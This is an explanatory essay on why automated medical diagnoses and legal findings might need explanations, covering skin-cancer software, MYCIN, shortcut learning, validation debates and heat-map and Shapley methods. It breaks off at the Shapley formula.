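# Why automated diagnoses and legal findings need explanations before they are released

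## What is an automated diagnosis, and what does it mean to explain one?

An automated diagnosis is a judgement about a patient's condition that software produces from data such as a photograph, a scan or a blood test. Courts and public authorities use similar programs, for instance to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Most of these programs are now machine-learning models, in which a training procedure uses thousands of examples to set the steps from data to result, instead of programmers writing them out. The model is usually a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow the steps between them.

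An explanation in this field is an account of why a system gave a particular result, meant for a particular reader. Computer scientists and doctors have asked for explanations since the 1970s, arguing that a result that can change someone's treatment, income or freedom should come with reasons. Critics reply that careful testing protects people better than any explanation does.

### From photograph to percentage

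In an invented case, a family doctor refers a woman with a dark mole on her calf to hospital. A nurse circles the mole with a surgical pen, and a photographer takes its picture using a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that makes structures in the skin easier to see. Diagnostic software analyses the picture and returns "melanoma, 83%".

The photograph enters the software as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. A neural network multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights. The last layer gives a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.83. No step in the calculation carries a label such as "irregular border".

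The weights come from training. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained thirty networks of this sort on a public collection of 5,403 harmless moles and 614 melanomas. A program that labeled every picture harmless would be right about 90% of the time but miss every cancer, so they made altered copies of the melanoma images and trained each network on equal numbers of moles and melanomas.

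Those equal numbers affect what a score means. Suppose the software behind the 83% was trained similarly, and 83% is exactly right for a collection that is half melanoma. The picture then multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9. But in the UK only 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer of any kind, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the record of an expert panel at the body that assesses treatments and devices for the health service in England. The odds of melanoma before the photograph are therefore at most 6 to 94, and multiplying them by 4.9 gives a probability of at most about 24%. A developer can correct a score for this, but a reader cannot tell from the figure on the screen whether anyone has.

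A network's high confidence does not establish that its diagnosis is correct. One of the networks that Young and colleagues trained classified a melanoma correctly with 0.999 confidence. Another, equally accurate overall, classified a melanoma as harmless with 0.996 confidence, and the evidence suggested that it had relied on the dark corners of the photograph.

Surgical ink can also affect a diagnosis. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without violet surgical ink. Without ink, the network correctly identified 90 of the 107 harmless moles as harmless. With ink, that fell to 49, but it rose to 104 when the researchers cropped the pictures tightly around the lesion. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on software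 for diagnosing skin conditions, describes how other researchers removed the lesion from the picture altogether and found that classifiers stayed accurate, presumably by relying on rulers, ink, hair and picture frames. So the woman's 83% could come from her mole, the nurse's ink or both, and the screen would show the same number in each case.

### Who decides, and what anyone knows about the system

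The hospital can use the 83% for decision support, where a professional takes it as advice and makes the decision, or for autonomous diagnosis, where the software issues the diagnosis and no professional reviews the case.

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, can do both. It analyses dermoscope pictures of lesions that family doctors have referred as possible cancers. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says it can run either with a "second read", in which a health professional reviews the output, or alone. When DERM runs alone and labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway, with the result and advice to keep watching the lesion. If it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. A dermatologist would therefore review the case of the woman with the 83% mole under either arrangement, but might never review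 the case of a patient whose mole scored low.

Autonomous discharge is now ordinary practice. In *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that DERM was going live across all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, adding 9 million people to the population it covers. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on two hospital sites that ran an autonomous pathway for 8,391 patients. There, 86% of patients consented to autonomous decision-making, and the software alone discharged 31% and 25% of cases. In one study that NICE considered, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had proposed. This is not an error rate, because a cautious reader may overturn a correct discharge, but many patients would have had a different next step without a second reader.

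For its assessment, NICE had a description of the whole system, covering its purpose, the data behind it and its measured error rates. It had no explanation of any single result. The error rates come from validation, which means testing a system on cases it was not built from to measure how often it is right and for which patients. The two main measures are sensitivity, the share of real cancers that the system flags, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it clears. From NHS use, the company reported a sensitivity of 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma. Its data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 could count towards those figures.

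Specificity varied much more, from 45% in one study to about 73% in others. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports a specificity of 24.4% for DERM+, a device from the same company, in a trial that included only lesions doctors had already chosen for biopsy. Readers need to know which lesions a study included to interpret its specificity.

The description also includes DERM's limits. DERM can name only six types of benign lesion and two of pre-cancer. It is unsuitable for palms, soles and nails, and about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway fall outside its scope. Of the two main studies, one included no people with black skin and in the other they made up 1%, so NHS England asks for a second read for every patient with black or brown skin. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and did not change the recommendations.

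All of this helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software and which patients to use it on. But the woman's dermatologist needs an explanation of her particular result to know whether the 83% came from the mole or the pen marks.

### Programs that printed their reasons

In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a medical program that could explain its diagnoses on request. It identified the bacteria behind an infection and recommended drugs. MYCIN was an expert system, so its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, which the team had gathered from specialists. Under Rule 9, if an organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test) and round, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", at a strength of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*.

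*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The program logged every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and it could translate any rule into English because the team had built all the rules from a library of 60 standard parts. In a sample session, the doctor types WHY at a prompt for whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program prints what it has established so far (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) and then the rule it is trying, which is that if the infection did not begin in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a particular family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up a level and shows why the program is trying to identify the family. The doctor can also type HOW to move down a level and see the basis for an earlier finding. When the doctor asks how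 the program established the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

The feature began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, one of them added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code, and the team then noticed that an English version would help physicians too. In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations first among the requirements for such a program.

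In its explanations, MYCIN could print a rule but not the reason the rule held. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces this limit to the rules themselves, which condensed a deeper knowledge of disease that nobody had written into the program.

Rule-based systems fell out of use mostly because writing the rules took so much labour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (González-Alday, García-Cuesta and colleagues, 2023) recounts that extracting knowledge from experts and keeping it up to date became a bottleneck, and the field moved to models trained on data. Those models perform far better on images, but the closest equivalent to printing a neural network's rules is printing its weights, which would help nobody. The 0.83 for the mole doesn't come with a sentence that a doctor could dispute, as MYCIN's 0.8 did.

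Developers can provide explanations in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation, such as a short decision tree. Or they can keep the black-box model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the result. In both cases, the part of the system that produces the explanation shown with a result is called the explanation module. Post hoc methods are more common. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 review of research on explaining skin-cancer software, which found post hoc methods in 27 of 29 studies.

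### A convincing account and a true one

Suppose the explanation module adds two findings to the woman's result and outlines each in white on the photograph: grey patterns, and black dots at the edge of the lesion. Chanda and colleagues built a system that presents its results in much the same way, drawing on a fixed list of signs that dermatologists use. The dermatologist looks, finds the dots and agrees.

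That explanation has plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to its reader, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model used to reach its result. Suppose someone edits the pen ring out of the photograph and the score falls from 83% to 20%. The score then depended mostly on the ink and little on the dots. The explanation is wrong about how the software reached its answer, even though the dots are there and the mole may even be a melanoma.

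Suppose we replace the text with a heat map, an overlay that colours the regions that most affected the score, and it highlights the pen ring. The ring is an absurd reason to suspect cancer, but the heat map is faithful because it shows what affected the score. It is also more useful than the text about the dots to a doctor deciding whether to believe the 83%.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a simple way to produce plausible but unfaithful explanations: training a text generator on explanations people have written and attaching it to a model. The generator will produce the sort of thing an expert would write, but nothing guarantees any link between its text and the model's calculation. They add that a reader cannot detect this fault by reading the explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need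 it. They consider faithfulness a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out.

Even a faithful heat map shows only which part of an image the software relied on, not why. Chanda and colleagues point out that if the map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the software relied on that feature. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so they use indirect tests, which can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still classes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

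### Three readers

A result is released when it passes from the system or professional that produced it to someone who must act on it or live with it. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022) stress in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* that an explanation has to suit its recipient and the recipient's purpose, and those purposes vary much between points of release.

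The clinician is usually the first person who needs the explanation. The woman's dermatologist has a few minutes with her and the picture, and must be able to decide whether to follow the software or overrule it in this case.

The patient also receives the result, through the clinician or, in autonomous diagnosis, directly. She needs to know what the result means, how certain it is, what to do if the mole changes and how to ask for a person to look at it. Lay members of NICE's committee worried that people cleared by software alone might not trust the result and would go back to their family doctor.

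Sometimes the result goes on to a court or a public authority. If the software had cleared the mole and a surgeon had removed a melanoma a year later, the woman might have sued. A judge would then read the result long after the event, with two parties disputing it, and would have to decide how much weight to give it and who had relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge who receives a reoffending prediction with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

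### The argument in four claims

The case for requiring an explanation before release combines four claims, each of which could hold without the others.

One reason to explain automated diagnoses is that explanations expose errors. In the surgical-ink study, heat maps linked the false alarms to the blue markings, and Young and colleagues used heat maps to find a network that relied on the corners of the picture. An accuracy figure would not have revealed either fault.

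Explanations also let professionals check results. In 1973 the medical-computing researcher G. Anthony Gorry, quoted in the MYCIN history, wanted a program to identify its steps and facts so that an expert could correct them. Supporters of explanations also hope that a stated reason will counter automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it does not flag, without enough independent checking.

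The MYCIN team argued that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so they must understand the basis of that advice well enough to accept the responsibility. Combi and colleagues also list accountability among the reasons clinical work requires explanations.

The remaining claim is that an explanation lets the person affected by a result understand it and object to it. The MYCIN team's own list of reasons leaves this one out and covers the people who build and use such programs. The woman has no way to dispute a score of 83% by itself, but if someone tells her that it rests on a dark ring around the mole, she can answer that the nurse drew the ring.

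## If a system has tested well, why ask it for an explanation?

NICE judged DERM on how often it was right, without an explanation of any single result, and many people who write about medical software agree with that approach. They argue that a hospital most needs to know the error rate, such as three missed cancers in a hundred, and that an explanation mainly adds another way for a doctor to be persuaded into a mistake. Their opponents reply that an error rate describes thousands of patients at once, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether the result on the screen is one of the errors.

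Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review in the journal BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making, analysed 34 publications that debate whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. They counted supporters and opponents over six years and found no consensus and no trend towards either side. Two philosophers came up repeatedly as leading figures in the debate: Alex London, who puts accuracy first, and Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice).

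### Errors that an average hides

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that doctors need both validation and explanations. A validated system still makes mistakes, which they divide into random errors, caused by noise in the data, and systematic errors, caused by bias. A biased system does predictably worse for patients unlike those in its training data.

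An average can hide a systematic error. Suppose software catches 90% of cancers in most patients but only 40% in a group that makes up 5% of the cancer cases. Its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 87.5%. The hospital sees a respectable figure and has no reason to suspect that the software misses most cancers in the small group.

Amann and colleagues think explanations can reveal such errors during ordinary care. When the software and the doctor disagree, the doctor can check whether the factors that drove the result make clinical sense for this patient. If they don't, she can overrule the software and report the case to the developer. Amann and colleagues concede that this works mostly for systematic errors. Random errors follow no pattern that a doctor could recognise, and if she agrees with a wrong result, she will probably never check the explanation.

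The paper also addresses a difficult comparison with laboratory tests. Doctors can't say why a particular blood sample gave a particular number, and hardly anyone objects. Amann and colleagues answer that people understand the chemistry of the test, and that software can offer an equivalent general explanation, such as a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients. Software can also show which features mattered for one patient, which a blood test can't. They accept that the general explanation may be enough for low-risk uses, but they hold that good performance is enough by itself only where no explanation is possible.

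One argument for explanations is that an accurate system may be built for a goal the patient doesn't share. A system built to maximise survival may recommend a treatment that a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering would refuse. No accuracy test would reveal the mismatch, because the system could be perfectly accurate about survival. But the patient could discover it from a general description of what the system optimises, without an explanation of her own result.

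Their paper is a conceptual analysis, so it offers reasons why explanations should help doctors but no measurements of whether they do. As evidence, supporters usually cite a few models that tested well but turned out to be wrong in ways nobody had expected.

### Asthma, hospital markers and COVID-19

Most of these models suffered from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but has no dependable link to the disease. Surgical ink in skin photographs is one such feature. The cases that made the problem famous are older, and people tend to give explanations too much credit for revealing them.

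In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. About 10% did. A hospital could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017), one of the researchers, recalls in his slides that a neural network was the most accurate method. The team was also training a rule-based model on the same data. This model was less accurate but easy to read. According to his account in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

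The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that patients with both usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The extra care pushed their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

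Validation on more patients from the same hospitals could not have caught this error. Those patients had received the same care, so a model scored better if it rated people with asthma as low risk. The team could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they had no way to find out what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted score, to use on patients.

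In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to pneumonia with a model that people could read and that gave up little or no accuracy. It calculates the log-odds of death (the logarithm of the odds) as a sum:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, asthma) + …

The model calculates the score by adding a constant, b, to values from a curve, f, for each factor and a grid, g, for each pair of factors that matter in combination. A doctor can look at the asthma term, see that it lowers the score, and remove it. The model found the asthma pattern again, but this time the team could see and correct it.

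In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of them, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai in New York, and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without. Random guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

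The explanation was that pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the other's. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so the hospital alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every other one, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps showed that it relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray.

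Amann and colleagues cite this case as an example of a problem that explanation methods let developers catch before clinical validation. Those methods might have caught it, but the network's score in Indiana revealed the problem first, and researchers then used the heat maps to help work out the cause.

Developers repeated the mistake when COVID-19 arrived. Many took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy ones from another, so an image's source almost perfectly predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way and found that the models did extremely well on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers then used heat maps and a second network that altered an image until the classifier changed its answer. Both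 methods indicated that the models were relying on features such as text at the edge of the image and the position of the shoulders.

Newer models still rely on shortcuts. The classifiers in *CAMEO* that stayed accurate without the lesion are one example, from 2026. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models on medical exam questions after removing the images that the questions are supposed to require. Leading models, including GPT-5, often still picked the right answer. They also produced convincing but flawed reasoning, so a reader who relied on the written explanations could easily have missed the problem that removing the images exposed.

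Researchers found the asthma rule by using a model they could read, and the X-ray shortcut by testing the system in another hospital. The COVID-19 researchers needed both kinds of evidence. In every case, the fault was found by researchers with a whole dataset, not by a doctor reading the explanation of one patient's result. These cases give developers a good reason to use explanations before a system reaches patients, but they are much weaker evidence for putting an explanation beside every result.

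### Medicine's own black boxes

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, starts from how little doctors understand about how their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors use both because experience and trials show that they work.

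Treatments based on mistaken theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because their theory of the disease implied that taking more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually proved the theory wrong. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar case from *Believing in black boxes* (McCoy, Brenna and colleagues, 2022), in which drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats were expected to protect people after a heart attack, but more of the people who took them died of irregular heartbeats. London concludes that a good trial is better evidence than a plausible account of mechanism, and that a hospital which picks a less accurate system because people can understand it will cause avoidable illness and death.

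The comparison with drugs has a weakness, according to one of the papers in the 2025 review. Doctors expect a drug that worked in a trial to work in much the same way in the next hospital. Software can perform worse when it moves to another hospital in the same city, because the cameras, the patients or the staff's habits differ. The X-ray network is an example. If the analogy holds at all, it supports testing in each new setting, which is much more testing than most systems get.

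Another critic in the review points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows what went into the decision. If her patient is much older than anyone in the trials, she can choose another treatment. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same with a black-box model, provided the developer publishes who was in the training data. That seems right for age or ethnicity, which any decent summary of a dataset includes. Such a summary would not have helped with asthma, because the pneumonia data included plenty of people with asthma and the problem was how hospitals had treated them.

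Those who share London's view can answer that the asthma case involved two different tasks. The network was accurate at the one it was tested on, predicting deaths among patients who received the usual care, but nobody had tested it on deciding whom to send home. London warns that understanding a model's associations can tempt people to use it for tasks nobody has validated it for. On this view, the team needed a trial of the actual decision. But such a trial would have sent some people with asthma home with pneumonia, while reading one rule was quicker and harmed no one.

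Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy a system loses by being explainable. Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that because interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, the best interpretable one can at most equal the best overall. That is true of the best models that could exist, but developers have to find theirs using limited data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many powerful models owe part of their lead to overfitting, or fitting quirks of a particular dataset, and that a more constrained model may do better on other data. The 2015 pneumonia model supports her argument, but it worked from a patient's age, history and test results. For photographs and scans, black-box models are still more accurate.

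Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Like Chanda and colleagues, they object that a heat map highlights an area but leaves the doctor to guess why it matters. On a chest X-ray, the highlighted area may contain both signs of pneumonia and the edge of the heart. How well a heat map reflects the model is a separate problem, which needs tests of faithfulness. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods can help developers audit a model, but for decisions about individual patients they would rather rely on thorough validation, including at outside hospitals.

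That fits the history of shortcuts rather well. It also narrows the disagreement with Amann and colleagues, who also want developers to check their models this way. The two sides still disagree about whether the doctor should get an explanation with each result.

Blackman and Veerapen think much of that dispute arises because many who argue for explanation confuse using an unexplained system with letting it decide. A doctor who consults a black-box model still has the examination, the patient's history and other tests, and can disagree with the model. They compare its output to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them without feeling bound by them. Blackman and Veerapen find no argument that makes explanations necessary for decision support, but they conclude that explanations are necessary when a black-box model diagnoses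 autonomously, mainly because of procedural fairness and European fundamental rights.

The distinction is useful, but it depends heavily on the doctor staying independent, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that she will. It is also a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, since software that only advises can be very accurate and change nothing. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software alone recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, yet dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of arrests, against 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) examined this kind of system and gave a more conditional answer than the 2020 paper. They found that whether an explanation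 adds anything depends on factors such as the system's validation, its role in the decision and who uses it.

Others give accuracy and explanation different roles. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about today's patient, and that the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it could improve care for future patients. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making*, calls for both validation in real clinics and practical explanations that, though incomplete, help a doctor and patient decide together.

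### A narrow question with an answer key

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is the strongest example for those who think good test results are enough. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, often without early symptoms, and eventually cause blindness. Doctors therefore want people with diabetes to have regular eye exams, but many never get them.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a system called IDx-DR at ten American primary care sites on 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after a short training course. Without a doctor reviewing its answer, the software then referred patients to an eye specialist if it detected more than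 mild retinopathy, and otherwise advised another screening in a year.

The researchers checked the software's answers against those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which graded wider and more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. They had set the pass marks in advance, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 participants they could analyse, the software achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. It could give a result for 96.1% of the people whose eyes were suitable for grading. American regulators authorised it in 2018, the first time they had allowed a system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

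A clinic can use those rates to plan. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy. The software refers 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers 84 of the 900 who don't have it, so about half of the people it sends to a specialist didn't need to go.

Explanations would add little here, for reasons specific to the task. The system answers one yes-or-no question, and people who never saw its output judged the same cases on an established scale, so its answers can be checked. A patient referred by mistake loses an afternoon, because the specialist looks at the eye directly. If the system misses the disease, the patient should be examined again in a year, which is usually soon enough to help because the disease tends to move slowly, but may be too late when it moves quickly. Many of these people would otherwise have had no examination.

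The trial supports black-box models less than it appears to. The developers built IDx-DR around separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and a further step combines their outputs. A person can't follow the whole calculation, but its parts correspond to things a specialist would recognise, which makes the system less able to rely on irrelevant details of the clinic. The trial is also a problem for Blackman and Veerapen's position. They defend unexplained software when a doctor makes the decision and reject it when the software works alone, yet some of the best evidence for relying on test results comes from software working alone. A narrow task with reliable correct answers to test against seems to matter at least as much as having a doctor present.

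### When the software beats the doctor

General diagnosis is a much wider task. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the system on the company's own site. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a coordinating program, or orchestrator, runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel works in steps, deciding what to ask the patient, choosing tests, and using the results to revise its hypotheses before it orders more tests.

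The method grew out of a test in an earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A doctor or a program starts with a short description of a patient and must request every other finding from a second program that holds the case file. This is harder than an exam question that lists the relevant facts, because a doctor or program that doesn't ask about a recent trip abroad won't learn of it.

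The 2026 study used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 based on the records of emergency patients admitted to hospital. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right on 83.2% of the journal cases and generalist physicians on 36.1%, though the physicians could consult reference works. On the emergency cases, the system was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%. The tests the system chose would have cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians chose.

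The orchestrator accounts for only part of the result. *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, a UA.News article that draws on a TechCrunch report, puts the accuracy of the GPT-5 language model at 78.9% with a short, basic prompt. The orchestrator added about four percentage points and cut the cost of tests by roughly $3,000 a case, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. The comparison did not include the specialists who would normally handle such difficult cases.

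Results like these raise a problem for anyone who wants a professional to check the software. Suppose there are 1,000 cases like those from the journal and, for simplicity, that the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. In about 532 cases the software is right and the physician wrong, and in about 61 the physician is right and the software wrong. If she overruled the software in half of these disagreements, picked at random, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 832 to about 596. If she could always tell who was right, it would rise to 893. In practice she could probably correct fewer of the software's mistakes than this, because the cases it gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too.

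Checking therefore has to mean finding some sign that separates the 61 cases from the 532, not diagnosing the patient again and preferring one's own answer. A reason could help here, because confirming a diagnosis is often much easier than thinking of it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an example from another *Science* study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI model went through an emergency patient's records and correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, might explain the illness. A doctor who had never thought of lupus could still open the record, find the history and order a test for inflammation.

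An explanation can help a doctor check a diagnosis even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached it. The model may have arrived at lupus in a way its explanation leaves out, but the doctor can still check whether the history it cites is in the patient's record. A reason that only describes the model, such as "this region contributed most to the score", gives her no fact about the patient to verify. But a recorded history of lupus can be true and irrelevant, and a fluent case for the wrong disease can consist entirely of true facts, so someone still has to ask what the explanation left out.

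Both of Microsoft's sets of cases were also simulations with known answers. Many people in real emergency departments turn out to have nothing seriously wrong, and patients forget things, contradict themselves and go home early. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to run the system alongside standard treatment for patients who consent, and to compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This comparison will be a better guide to how the system performs in a hospital.

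### The unusual patient and the unfamiliar clinic

Even an excellent trial has too few patients to measure accuracy well in small groups. About 200 people in the retinopathy trial had the disease the software was built to detect. A group that made up 5% of them would have had ten members, and if the software caught nine of those ten, its true sensitivity for the group could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The trial may have included nobody comparable to a patient with two rare conditions and a transplanted kidney. Larger trials help with the groups that someone thought to count, but every patient has some unusual combination of traits that nobody thought to count.

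A doctor could learn from a published description of the test population that her patient falls outside it, but not what to do next. Suppose the pneumonia model rates a woman with asthma as low risk, and its explanation shows that asthma lowered the score. A doctor who knows that the patient has not yet been treated can see that the score should be higher. A more accurate average for people with asthma would not show her this, because it would describe people who did get treatment. Cases like this are the best argument for explaining individual results, but the explanation has to be faithful and the doctor has to have time to read it.

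A system that tested well can also have trouble in a clinic unlike the test sites. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye-screening software in clinics in Thailand. The software had matched specialists in development. In the clinics, nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the software rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months as too poor to grade. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist elsewhere, including some whose photographs a nurse could see were fine.

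Explaining why the software graded one eye as healthy would not have helped these patients. The clinics needed darker rooms, and someone had to try the system there to find that out. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that such problems concern the quality of the system and its data, and that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

Local testing is slow, however. To measure sensitivity to within about seven percentage points, a clinic needs around 100 people who have the disease. If one patient in ten has it, the clinic must screen 1,000 people and pay a specialist to examine them all, and it may have to repeat the test when it buys a new camera. Most clinics will use the software long before they have measured its sensitivity. If a heat map keeps highlighting the reflection of a ceiling lamp, staff can notice in the first week.

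## Do explanation methods show what the model actually did?

If a heat map keeps highlighting the reflection of a ceiling lamp, a clinic needs to know whether the network relies on that reflection or the map is wrong. Each explanation method computes something specific about a model, often something narrower than readers assume. Researchers can test whether an explanation accurately reflects what the model did, and the results are mixed even for the most widely used methods.

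### Heat maps

Explanations of medical images are usually heat maps, and Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make them. It needs the image, the trained network and the diagnosis being explained.

An image network condenses a picture as it processes it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a network that turns a chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with 1,024 numbers in each cell. Each number measures how strongly the cell shows some pattern that the network learned in training. For each pattern, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the pattern became slightly stronger, and averages this over the grid to get a weight, α. The heat in each cell is then

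heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

where A₁ is the strength of the first pattern in that cell, A₂ the strength of the second, and so on. The software stretches the grid over the picture and colours it, typically with red for the hottest areas.

The smooth red patch the doctor sees on the map is a stretched version of a few coarse cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The map also leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, because the formula turns negative totals into zero. Before that step, the cells in a network of this design add up to the raw score minus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map only distributes the score across the picture, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the score is right.

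LIME, another common method, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the picture into segments, blacks out random combinations of them and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which segments are visible, and the weights become the heat map. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) used 10,000 altered copies of each picture, but even then the weighted sum only approximates the network.

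### Dividing up the credit

Developers often use Shapley values to explain models that work from a list of facts about a patient. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In medicine, they divide the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline among the facts about that patient.

Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% with no information about the patient. With feature A alone it gives 20%, with feature B alone 30%, and with both 60%. The credit each feature gets depends on which one the model receives first, so the method averages over both orders.

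| Order | Points credited to A | Points credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The averages add up to 50 points, the full rise from 10% to 60%. The reader usually sees them as a bar chart, with A at +20 and B at +30.

With n features, the credit for feature i is

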